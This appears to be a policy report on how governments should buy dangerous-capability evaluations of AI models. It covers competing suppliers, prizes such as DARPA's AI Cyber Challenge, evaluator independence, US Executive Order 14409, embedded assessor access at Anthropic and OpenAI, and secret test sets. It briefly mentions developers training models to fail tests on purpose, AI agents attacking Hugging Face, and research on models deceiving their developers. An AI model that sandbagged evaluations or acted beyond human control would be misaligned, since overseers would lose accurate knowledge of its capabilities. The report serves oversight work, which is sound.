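The main argument against parallel suppliers is that there aren't enough experts, so three contracts could pay for the same few people, who would have less time for each. SecureBio, for example, has worked for both the American center and the European Commission, and Scale AI partnered with it on Zhang and colleagues' trial of novices doing biology problems on a computer. SaferAI is part of the European consortium and reviewed AISI's methods. FAR.AI is working on two of the six European lots. According to the Future of Life Institute, Kai Zenner,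 an adviser in the European Parliament, has warned that governments are losing technical experts to better-paid jobs at technology companies.

These organizations also work for AI developers in some cases, which can rule out some of the few qualified bidders.

Parallel teams duplicate costs too. Each team needs secure computers, legal advice and time to learn the buyer's rules. The buyer needs more staff to supervise the teams and someone to score them all the same way.

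The best reason to limit the number of suppliers may be that each one could leak hazardous knowledge. People who write a detailed biological threat model learn which steps stop most attackers, and people who test an AI model against it learn which of those obstacles AI removes. If each supplier had a 2 percent chance of leaking this knowledge during a contract, the chance that at least one of three suppliers would leak it would be almost 6 percent. The extra risk is easier to justify in cybersecurity, where teams can work on simulated networks and much of the relevant knowledge is already public.

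A buyer can get many of the benefits of using several suppliers without paying each one to do all the work. It could pay one supplier to write the threat model and the tasks, then have several teams compete at elicitation. A prize can also bring in more teams at low cost, if the tasks are safe to share.

### A $3 million example

Suppose a ministry has $3 million to find out how well a model can break into simulated networks. It could give one supplier a large contract, or it could give three suppliers small six-month contracts and then continue with the one that gets the best performance from the model on tasks none of them has seen. Research agencies call the second approach down-selection.

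In this example, each supplier spends $200,000 to set up secure computers and train staff. The ministry pays a separate team to prepare the tasks and score the results, and this work costs more with three suppliers.

| | One large contract | Three small contracts, then one |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and scoring | $0.4 million | $0.6 million |
| First six months | Included below | $1.2 million ($0.4 million each) |
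| Main contract | $2.6 million | $1.2 million |
| **Total** | **$3 million** | **$3 million** |
| Set-up costs within the total | $0.2 million | $0.6 million |
| Elicitation work by the final supplier | $2.4 million | $1.4 million |

The final supplier does $1 million less work under down-selection, but the ministry is much more likely to end up with a good supplier.

Hiring several suppliers helps more when the ministry can't judge them well from their proposals. Suppose each bidder has an even chance of being strong or weak at elicitation. With one contract, the ministry has a 50 percent chance of ending up with a weak supplier. With three, that chance falls to 12.5 percent, the chance that all three are weak, as long as the ministry can recognize a strong team after six months. A hundred tasks would usually be enough to identify a strong team if strong teams scored 20 points higher than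 weak ones.

Now suppose that a strong supplier with the larger budget would get the model to succeed on 55 percent of the tasks and a weak one 30 percent. With the smaller budget, each would score 5 points lower. The expected results are:

One contract: 0.5 × 55 + 0.5 × 30 = 42.5 percent.

Three contracts: 0.875 × 50 + 0.125 × 25 = about 47 percent.

Down-selection comes closer to what the model can do. But if each bidder had a 90 percent chance of being strong, the single contract would score 52.5 percent and down-selection about 50. The two options score the same when the chance is about 80 percent. A ministry that has worked with an excellent evaluator before should probably hire it again, while one buying its first evaluation should start with several evaluators.

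The better choice also depends on how much the extra money helps. If the larger budget raised scores by 15 points instead of 5, the single contract would be better even if the ministry knew nothing about the bidders. The ministry could ask bidders for evidence, such as how much their scores rose in past evaluations when they spent more.

If the ministry chooses down-selection, it should announce the selection rule before the teams start. For example, the team with the highest success rate on unseen tasks might advance, with cost as the tiebreaker if the gap is too small to be meaningful. The ministry should also keep the right to continue with two teams or none. If all three do badly, spending another $1.2 million on the best of them would probably be a waste.

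The ministry may want to set aside about $200,000 of the main contract to have the runner-up check the result by running the winner's setup on new tasks. The runner-up already has secure computers and trained staff. The ministry's scoring team should supervise those runs, because the runner-up has little reason to make the winner look good.

For a biological evaluation, the ministry could base the first round entirely on harmless laboratory problems. Only the supplier that advanced would then see the real threat model, so competition would not increase the number of organizations that have it.

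## Decide when a prize works better than a contract

Down-selection still requires a ministry to pick its first three suppliers from their proposals. With a prize, the ministry instead announces the result it wants and how it will check that result, then pays whoever achieves it. Entrants pay for their own failed attempts, and a team the ministry has never heard of can win.

The ministry gives up some control in return. It can't redirect an entrant who is wasting time, and good firms may stay away if they can't afford to work for nothing. It also has to get the rules right before anyone starts, because entrants will work toward whatever the rules reward.

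### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

In 2023, DARPA worked with ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, to launch the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for software that finds and repairs flaws without human help. DARPA had planned to support small companies through a federal research-funding program but announced a prize track instead (DARPA, 2023). A panel of government experts rated each company's written plan for its system, and the top seven companies received $1 million each (DARPA, 2024). The others could still compete in the open track.

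DARPA paid $29.5 million in prizes: $7 million for those written plans, $14 million to the seven teams that reached the final, and only $8.5 million for results in the final. It therefore took on much of the risk that a pure prize would leave with entrants. Even so, at least 32 of the 42 teams in the semifinal won nothing.

| Finalist | Small business award | Semifinal award | Final prize | Total | Final score |
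|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | None | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | $1 million | $2 million | $3 million | $6 million | 219.4 |
| Theori | None | $2 million | $1.5 million | $3.5 million | 210.7 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | None | $2 million | None | $2 million | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | $1 million | $2 million | None | $3 million | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $1 million | $2 million | None | $3 million | 105.0 |
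| Lacrosse | $1 million | $2 million | None | $3 million | 9.6 |

Four of the seven companies that the panel chose reached the final, where they came second, fifth, sixth and last. The winner, Team Atlanta, came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, and may not have been eligible for a small business award. If DARPA had given contracts only to the seven companies with the best plans, it would have missed the winner.

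The early awards also narrowed the gap in total winnings between teams. Lacrosse scored less than 3 percent as many points as Team Atlanta but earned half as much money. That may be worth it to keep small teams in the contest, but a buyer who wants the best result to earn much more than the rest should pay out more of the money at the end.

For the semifinal, in August 2024, the organizers planted flaws in five widely used programs, including the Linux kernel. Teams found 22 of these flaws and repaired 15, according to DARPA (2024), and they also found one real flaw in the database program SQLite. But the rules hurt teams that were good at repairing flaws and bad at finding them, because a team had to prove that a flaw existed before it could get credit for a repair. In the final, DARPA tested each repair against the proofs from every team. Before the final, it also held three unscored practice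 rounds so that teams and organizers could find problems in their systems.

The final ran for about 143 hours in August 2025. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for AI models. The organizers planted 63 flaws in 48 scored challenges. Teams could not touch their systems once the contest began. The systems could use the internet only to reach approved AI models and the resources they needed to build their software, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's description of its system.

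### How the scoring worked

DARPA based the points on how much work a submission would save a software developer. A team could earn up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw, which proved that the flaw existed, up to 6 for a repair, and 1 for correctly judging whether a warning from another program was real. *SoK* gives the full formula.

The organizers multiplied these points by a factor that fell from 1 to 0.5 over the time allowed:

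time factor = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time).

A repair submitted halfway through a 12-hour challenge therefore earned 6 × 0.75, or 4.5 points. An extra hour spent checking the repair lowered its score by only a quarter of a point.

A second multiplier penalized inaccurate work. If r is the share of a team's submissions on a challenge that were accurate, the team kept this fraction of its points:

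accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴.

A team with 90 percent accuracy lost almost none of its score, and one with 50 percent lost only about 6 percent. At 30 percent accuracy, the loss was about 24 percent. DARPA kept the penalty small to leave room for experiments, but this also meant that teams lost little by guessing moderately. Theori still guessed so much that the penalty moved it from second place to third, which cost it $1.5 million.

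Teams could earn up to 7 more points by correctly linking a proof, a repair and a warning that concerned the same flaw, but a wrong link lost them as many points as a correct one would have earned. A link was therefore worth submitting only if the team thought it was more likely to be right than wrong. Of the teams' 99 linked submissions, 91 were correct.

DARPA had learned from an earlier contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014–2016, that a scoring formula can fail badly. One competitor later simulated an entry that did nothing and concluded that it would have come third, according to *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019). Anyone designing a prize should test the scoring formula with a do-nothing entry before announcing the prize.

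### What the teams found and repaired

Together, the finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The semifinal figures were 37 and 25 percent. The systems had clearly improved, but the two rounds used different flaws, so the comparison doesn't show by how much. *SoK* reports that in later tests, a standard technique that feeds a program many varied inputs found 34 of the final's 63 flaws by itself.

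A prize for finding planted flaws is much easier to judge than one for finding real flaws, because the organizers know where they put the planted ones. Even so, DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected this to 63. Real flaws were even harder to count. DARPA reported 18, with repairs for 11, while *SoK* counts 25, with repairs for 12. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that outside engineers reproduced 27 issues, some of which were not security problems by the affected projects' own standards.

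Checking repairs took more work than checking discoveries. A crash proves that a flaw exists, but a repair can stop the crash and still leave the program wrong. The organizers therefore checked repairs by hand after the contest, according to *PatchIsland* (2026). About 16 percent of Team Atlanta's repairs and 21 percent of Trail of Bits' were inaccurate, and both were among the more accurate teams.

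The ranking depended heavily on which systems kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori competed well early but nearly stopped scoring partway through, perhaps because one challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory and never recovered. Teams chose which activity records to upload, so it is hard to tell a crash from a lack of skill. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a crash could be mistaken for evidence that a model is safe, so the buyer should make complete activity records a condition of payment.

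DARPA's most quoted figure is an average cost of about $152 per task. According to its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a task is any successful submission, including one that only judges a warning, and the cost covers only computing and model fees. Those fees totaled $359,000, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that teams repaired, excluding salaries and prizes.

### What happened to the software

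DARPA required finalists to release their systems as open-source software, and four teams did so on the day of the results. But Chin, Kim and colleagues report in *OSS-CRS* that seven months later, all seven systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams." The teams had built them for the contest's cloud service, which had since shut down. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines. Chin and colleagues adapted it to run without the cloud service, and it then found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects.

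DARPA and ARPA-H had also set aside $1.4 million for teams that used their systems on important real software. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they had paid $830,000 by March 2026 for 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, an average of $10,000 per flaw. The teams first had to change their systems to produce reports that software maintainers could read, because in the contest the systems only had to send data to a scoring program.

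Operators of critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt the technology. By spring 2026, Theori had agreements with fewer than five of them. Trail of Bits had more success in a project with the US health department to find flaws in medical devices. Open-source projects have benefited more. Woeste reports that the Fuzzing Brain team has found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and that maintainers have fixed 36 of the flaws.

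The contest produced useful technology, but the follow-on prize and later repair work did much to bring it into use. A buyer who wants a working evaluation tool should hold back part of the prize until another organization has installed the tool and reproduced the winning score.

### A contract and a prize for the same problem

IARPA used both a prize and a contract program for forecasting in 2019. Its Hybrid Forecasting Competition was the contract program, despite the name. It followed ACE, the agency's earlier forecasting tournament, and studied whether people forecast better with help from statistical models. Raytheon BBN and the University of Southern California led the two teams, and the nonprofit MITRE tested them. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* reports a main result of a 10 percent gain in accuracy over human forecasts alone.

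*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes the Southern California team's part in an eight-month trial with 398 questions. The team randomly assigned 547 people to see historical data, to see that data and a model's forecasts, or to adjust the model themselves. The test-and-evaluation team ran a control group of 538 people who got neither charts nor model forecasts. The control group used a different website, which may explain part of any difference in results. Each team could submit up to 100 versions of its forecasts, and the paper reports the best one, which probably makes the gain look somewhat larger than it was.

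IARPA could specify this trial in detail because it was paying for the work. Prize entrants have little reason to run a control group, so a prize is a poor way to learn why a method works.

The prize was the Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge, which IARPA ran twice. ODNI's *IARPA Announces the Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge to Improve Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2018) lists a total of $200,000 in prizes for the first round. First place was worth $20,000, plus a $40,000 bonus if the winner reached a further performance standard. IARPA announced at the end that nobody had earned the bonus. The best entries did about as well as a benchmark based on ACE's winning methods, and none did significantly better.

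In the second round, which began in May 2019, IARPA replaced the single bonus with a scale. IARPA's *Geopolitical Forecasting [GF] Challenge 2* sets out the terms:

| Improvement on the benchmark | Shares for a top-five team | Total bonus pool if the winner reaches this level |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5% | 1 | $30,000 |
| At least 10% | 2 | $60,000 |
| At least 15% | 3 | $90,000 |
| At least 20% | 4 | $120,000 |

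Readers can infer from the payments how far the top teams beat the benchmark. The winner, who competed as "cassandre," received $69,923.08. First place paid $33,000, and the remaining $36,923.08 is, to the cent, four thirteenths of $120,000. The winner must therefore have beaten the benchmark by at least 20 percent. By the same arithmetic, second and third place beat it by between 15 and 20 percent, fourth by between 10 and 15, and fifth by between 5 and 10.

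That looks better than the contract program's 10 percent, but the two programs used different forecasters and baselines. About 1,200 teams registered for the prize, and each could enter up to 40 methods, so luck probably helped the winner. IARPA had also barred the contract teams from entering.

The prize was cheap partly because IARPA supplied the expensive parts. It wrote the questions, scored the answers and gave every entrant a live stream of forecasts from hundreds of people. IARPA also got less in return, receiving a copy of the forecasts and a description of each method but no license to use the methods. DARPA got working code that anyone could use, because it had made releasing the code a condition of its own prize.

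### How a bonus scale shapes effort

A single large bonus motivates only teams that think they can reach the standard, and a team that passes it early can stop. A scale of bonuses gives more teams something to aim for, but it also creates several thresholds instead of one.

If the winner of the second challenge had finished 19 percent above the benchmark and the other four teams' results had been the same, the pool would have been $90,000 and the winner's bonus $22,500. The last percentage point was therefore worth about $14,400. Improving from 15 to 19 percent, or from 20 to 30, would have added nothing to the bonus. The winner's last point also benefited the other teams because it enlarged the pool.

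IARPA also scored unanswered questions. If a team skipped one, IARPA scored it as if the team had given every possible answer an equal chance, which usually led to a bad score. Teams therefore couldn't improve their results by answering only easy questions.

The water ministry described earlier set its threshold for action at 30 percent of simulated networks, but it shouldn't pay a bonus for reaching that figure. Teams might stop at 31 percent, and the ministry wouldn't learn whether the model could reach 60. It should instead pay for every additional network, with no upper limit. It should also pay more for networks that take a human expert longer to break into, or teams will spend all their time on the easy ones.

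### Where a prize becomes dangerous

Breaking into an isolated test network is a good task for a prize, because judges can use a hidden string and complete logs to check success more easily than they could check a software repair. A government may not have to build the networks, since Britain's AISI already uses simulated ones, called cyber ranges.

But the government shouldn't copy DARPA's rule on releasing code. DARPA's finalists built systems that repair flaws as well as find them, and *SoK* argues that the benefit to defenders outweighs the risk that criminals will learn from the designs. The case for releasing a scaffold that only makes a model better at breaking in is weaker. The government should run the entries on its own machines, keep a copy of the winner and forbid entrants from publishing their code.

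A biological or chemical prize would be much riskier, because the entries themselves could be dangerous. An open contest to get the best weapons advice from a model would pay people to produce that advice, and the losers would keep what they had produced. In the earlier example, each supplier had a 2 percent chance of leaking hazardous knowledge. At that rate, with 42 entrants, as in DARPA's semifinal, the chance of at least one leak would be about 57 percent. The government also couldn't check the winning entry safely.

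A defender of prizes could reply that the government can remove most of the danger by vetting entrants and setting harmless tasks, such as having a model coach novices through growing safe cells. With five vetted entrants, the chance of a leak in the same example would be about 10 percent even if the work were hazardous, and much less if it were harmless.

Some problems would remain. Prompts that make a model good at coaching people through laboratory work may work just as well for a dangerous experiment, and vetted entrants would still remember them. Limiting entry to a short approved list also removes much of the reason for a prize, which is to let unexpected teams win. If each entrant had to show that its method helps people, it would need to run its own human trial, and few teams would pay for one just for a chance of winning.

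### A short test for buyers

A buyer can decide between a prize and a contract by asking three questions:

- **Can we check success cheaply and safely?** If checking takes a long trial or a panel of experts, the buyer can afford to check only a few entries and should choose a few suppliers instead.
- **Can we screen entrants without excluding the people we want?** A harmless contest may need only an identity check. If the work requires security clearances, most unexpected teams will be unable to enter.
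- **Will the losing work still be useful?** Failed attempts to break into a network are evidence about the model's limits, as long as the buyer gets the logs. Losing work can also be worthless, or even dangerous if it contains advice on making weapons.

| Proposed contest | Check success? | Screen entrants? | Use losing work? | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get a model to break into an isolated network | Yes, automatically | Yes | Yes, from the logs | Prize |
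| Get a model to coach novices through a harmless laboratory task | Only with a human trial | Yes, but the field shrinks | Partly | Contract |
| Get a model to help plan a biological attack | Not safely | Not well enough | No, it adds to the danger | No contest; at most a contract with one vetted supplier |

A government with several of these questions to answer can use both methods. It could offer a prize for the best general-purpose scaffold, tested only on harmless problems, and then give the winning software to a vetted contractor to use on the sensitive problems.

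## Separate those who set the test from those who are tested

A contractor that passes a security check may still be a poor judge of a model if it depends on the model's developer. Suppose a government has promised to act if a model breaks into 30 percent of simulated networks, and the contractor has got it to 27 percent. Another week of work on the prompts might push the score past 30, but a contractor that needs the developer's goodwill can stop at 27 and report that score without falsifying anything.

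Research agencies reduce this problem by keeping the people who score the work apart from the people who want a good score.

### How research agencies divide the work

In ReSCIND, IARPA's cyber-defense program, the examiners came from a national laboratory, a university laboratory and a nonprofit. NIST had a similar job in TrojAI. These organizations get their money from long-term government work, so their income should depend little on whether a performer succeeds.

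The separation was incomplete. IARPA told every ReSCIND team to study two particular biases and let each team propose at least three more. The teams also developed success metrics for their own defenses. For each piece of software meant to detect a bias in an attacker, they had to name at least one established method the examiners could use to check it. The teams could help design the measurements because they knew their own inventions best. But IARPA set the thresholds, and the test-and-evaluation team ran its own experiments with human attackers.

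A buyer of AI evaluations could divide the roles in the same way. The developer often knows best which tools and settings suit its model, so the evaluator should ask for its advice, but the developer should not run or score the official test.

DARPA set a stricter conflict-of-interest rule in SCORE, its program on the reliability of published research: no organization could join more than one of the three kinds of team. A group that both collected the replication results and built software to predict them could have tuned the software to those results. A group that supplied both the human judgments and the software would have had a reason to make the judgments easy to match. The rule was easy to enforce because DARPA only had to check which team an organization had joined, not assess its motives. But it kept organizations that were good at two of the jobs from doing both.

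Neither rule is enough for frontier models. IARPA could stop paying its performers, but a government usually has no such leverage over an AI developer, which also controls access to the model. The buyer therefore has to examine the developer's ties to everyone else involved.

### Ties between evaluators and developers

The most obvious tie between evaluators and developers is financial, and it can take the form of free computing. METR took no payment from Anthropic for an assessment it published in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but it used free tokens from the company. On its website, METR lists five developers that have given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer withdrew its tokens, that might disrupt METR's other work as well as its tests.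 METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could probably afford to replace some of the tokens, but smaller evaluators may not be able to.

A company that sells training data to a developer could lose a customer by reporting an alarming result about that developer's model. Its experts might also write both the test questions and the training examples, so the model could be trained on material very close to the test. Buyers should ask about both risks whenever a supplier builds AI data sets as well as tests, as Scale AI does.

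Access and friendship are harder to deal with. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside. The comparison is fair, but there are far more accountants than people who can evaluate frontier models.

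The same few organizations also work for both governments and AI developers. SecureBio, part of the European Commission's consortium, is also an evaluator for Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR gives technical help to the European AI Office and has agreements to assess both Anthropic and OpenAI from the inside. These ties don't show that either evaluator is biased, and a government that refused every evaluator with ties to a developer might have almost nobody to hire. Governments therefore need remedies narrower than a ban.

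| Tie | How it can distort a result | Contract remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer funding | The evaluator avoids findings that might end the funding | No money or free computing from the tested developer during the contract and for a year on either side; the buyer pays for computing | A higher price and fewer bidders |
| Sales of training data | An alarming result may lose a customer; test questions may reach the model | No sales to the tested developer in the same subject; separate staff for tests and training data | Some firms with many expert question writers won't bid |
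| Dependence on access | The evaluator goes easy on the developer so that it can test the next model | The government negotiates access and passes it to whichever supplier it chooses | Staff time; the developer may refuse unless a law requires access |
| Staff movement and friendships | Evaluators go easy on friends or future employers | Disclosure, recusal, and a waiting period before joining the developer | Higher pay and slower work |
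| A right to edit reports | Readers never see the most important evidence | The developer may mark trade secrets, but the government receives everything | Secure storage, legal advice, and a more guarded developer |

Recusal can slow an evaluation more than one might expect. If a supplier has 12 qualified people and four have close ties to the developer, the other eight will need about three weeks for a job that all 12 could do in two. That is a serious delay when a company plans to release the model within a month. The buyer could instead let people with ties build tools and write software, but keep them out of decisions about when to stop elicitation, how to score results and what to report.

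### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

For cyber capabilities, the US government has given itself most of these jobs. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no further public definition of the term.

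The order also directed them to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. The order calls for safeguards to protect confidentiality and intellectual property and to guard against insider risk.

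White House gives the agencies these roles in testing:

| Agency or official | Role |
|---|---|
| Treasury | Joint lead on the benchmark and the voluntary framework |
| National Security Agency (NSA), for the Department of War | Joint lead; its director makes the determination on covered frontier models |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), for Homeland Security | Joint lead; consulted on the determination |
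| National Cyber Director | Consulted on both |
| President's science and technology assistant | Consulted on both |
| NIST, for the Commerce Department | Consulted on the benchmark and framework, but not named for the determination |

NIST's small role is surprising because its testing center, then called CAISI, had more public experience evaluating frontier models than any other agency in the table.

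The order is not entirely clear about what the NSA director decides. It directs the agencies to "determine the threshold" and then assigns "such a determination" to the director. That could mean choosing the threshold, deciding whether a particular model has reached it, or both. Critics generally assume that the director at least decides on each model. In any case, the NSA helps build the test and makes the final decision on a central part of it.

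Developers can decline to take part, since the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service warns that this voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers decline, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the administration has used stronger measures, such as requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers may therefore expect a high score to lead to less voluntary measures.

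### Should one agency set the standard and apply it?

The main objection to having the same body set the standard and verify the results is that nobody outside it can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this weakens the framework's credibility, because no outside party with the right expertise validates the results.

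IARPA also wrote its own standards, but it published them and gave the scoring to a separate team. Publishing standards lets outsiders spot errors. For example, anyone who reads IARPA's draft for ARCADE, its program on an AI assistant for engineers, can see that one formula would reward a less accurate system. A similar error in a classified benchmark could go uncorrected for years, because the companies it hurts may never see the formula.

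The NSA may also have an interest in the outcome. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Under the order, developers give the government early access to covered models, so a lower threshold would cover more models. There is no public evidence that this interest has influenced the threshold, but a separate examiner would make that suspicion easier to dismiss.

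*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) adds that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. Hickok doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them. That could matter to American developers, who want to sell to those governments.

There is still a good case for a single authority with security clearances, partly because it is faster. If an outside center needed five days to set up a secure copy of a model and ten to repeat the tests, it would use half of the 30-day window.

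Secrecy also has benefits. Hickok acknowledges that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Every additional organization that holds the tests or the model is another target. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. In the May incident, they tried to reach internal data through an opening METR had left by mistake, but failed. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Keeping everything in one place is also risky, and the Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems full of sensitive model details could attract attackers too.

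The NSA probably knows more about sophisticated attacks than most outside evaluators do, because of its intelligence work. A civilian agency would need years to build up the same knowledge, if it could at all.

These are strong reasons to let the NSA run classified tests but weaker reasons to let it work unchecked, because some outside organizations already have clearances and secure buildings. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research and development centers as third-party assessors. These centers do long-term research for government sponsors, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't rely on AI developers for money. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a MITRE center, so two of the organizations behind ReSCIND's test team could do a similar job. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final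 decision.

According to the proposal, another layer would take time and money, but the cost is manageable because the centers already have contracts, staff and facilities. Much of the delay is also avoidable. A center could check the benchmark before any model arrives, by looking for broken tasks and running it on models with known abilities. When a new model came in, the center could rerun a random fifth of the tasks while the NSA ran the full set. The center would hold up a decision only if their results disagreed.

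The centers are less independent of the government than they are of developers. For many of them, the main sponsor is the Defense Department. The NSA is part of that department, so a center might hesitate to report that the NSA had set a bad threshold. Its findings should also go to a body outside the department, such as NIST or the congressional committees that oversee intelligence. The centers would also have to show that they are good at eliciting a new model's capabilities, which a long relationship with the government doesn't prove.

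### What Anthropic and OpenAI gave their evaluators

Developers have meanwhile made their own arrangements. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behavior; and Goodfire, a company that analyzes what happens inside models (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

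The details of Anthropic's offer appear in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the company. OpenAI negotiated separate terms with each assessor. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe their respective terms in unusual detail.

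| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff | Apollo: six staff for four months; Transluce: six weeks |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, records and evaluations, which differ by assessor |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not on an approved list |
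| Redactions | Only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
| Blocking publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether it finds them justified | Apollo and Transluce may explain how redactions affected their conclusions |

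Anthropic's terms are clearly broader. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an outside researcher complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these arrangements, for which no standards exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

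Some of OpenAI's terms are worth copying, though. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take complaints directly to that committee. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo's terms bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

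The four assessors also differ in their independence. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI pays its computing costs. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

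METR's first major report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much redactions can matter. METR explains that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to take METR's judgment largely on trust.

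Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that report, whereas its October announcement limited redactions to narrow categories. The work had begun in August, which may explain the difference. A government should read the contract for each assessment, because a public announcement may not describe its terms accurately.

METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the broad right. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator worried about losing access might have left out that disagreement.

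### What a public contract should demand

OpenAI's first assessments mostly concern whether its models misbehave and whether its safeguards would detect it. They are useful, but a health ministry couldn't use them to learn whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon. A public contract should cover the dangerous capability the government is worried about, including in models the developer uses only internally.

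Testing should also cover models in training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have caught an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier. A government needs this earlier testing if it is worried about models acting beyond human control, but can do without it if it is mainly worried about criminals using a released model.

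The government should hold the right of access and assign it to a supplier. The developer could object to an evaluator in writing, on grounds of security or a conflict of interest, and the government would decide. In Transluce's case, OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. A developer with both powers can keep out a difficult evaluator without changing the report.

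The evaluator should also be able to interview employees in private. If the developer can learn who talked, people with bad news will be less likely to come forward. The contract can still require the evaluator to check what it hears before relying on it.

Developers reasonably want time to repair a flaw before anyone publishes it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI included this among its principles for assessors. The contract could delay publication by 30 days for a flaw that others could exploit, with no delay for findings that would not help an attacker. In either case, the government should get the full report at the same time as the developer.

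A contract with the evaluator can't impose any of this on the developer, so the government needs a second agreement with the developer. The European Commission can use its legal powers if a company refuses. The American agencies have to persuade companies, but the signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The government could publish standard terms and ask every signatory to accept them, so that no developer would have to offer more access than its competitors.

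Some developers will still refuse. The government should then drop its demand for private interviews or for access during training before it gives up the unredacted report. Officials who have read all the evidence can act on a danger even if the public never sees the details, but they can do little about one that the developer has removed from the report.

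## Keep the test material secret and check for overfitting

Even an independent evaluator can get a misleading result if the developer has seen the test. A model trained on the questions may score well without having the skill they are meant to measure. A developer that wants a low score could instead train its model to fail those questions, and the government would then underestimate the danger.

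Overfitting means adapting to practice or test material in a way that doesn't carry over to new material of the same kind. Researchers use the term contamination for test material leaking into a model's training data. The main defense is a sequestered test, whose material the examiner keeps secret from those being tested. Scale AI's private DualChem questions are one example.

IARPA began running sequestered tests for its TrojAI program in 2020. The secret material seems to have stayed secret, but the software IARPA was testing overfitted anyway, mostly to the material IARPA had made public.

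### A program to find hidden triggers

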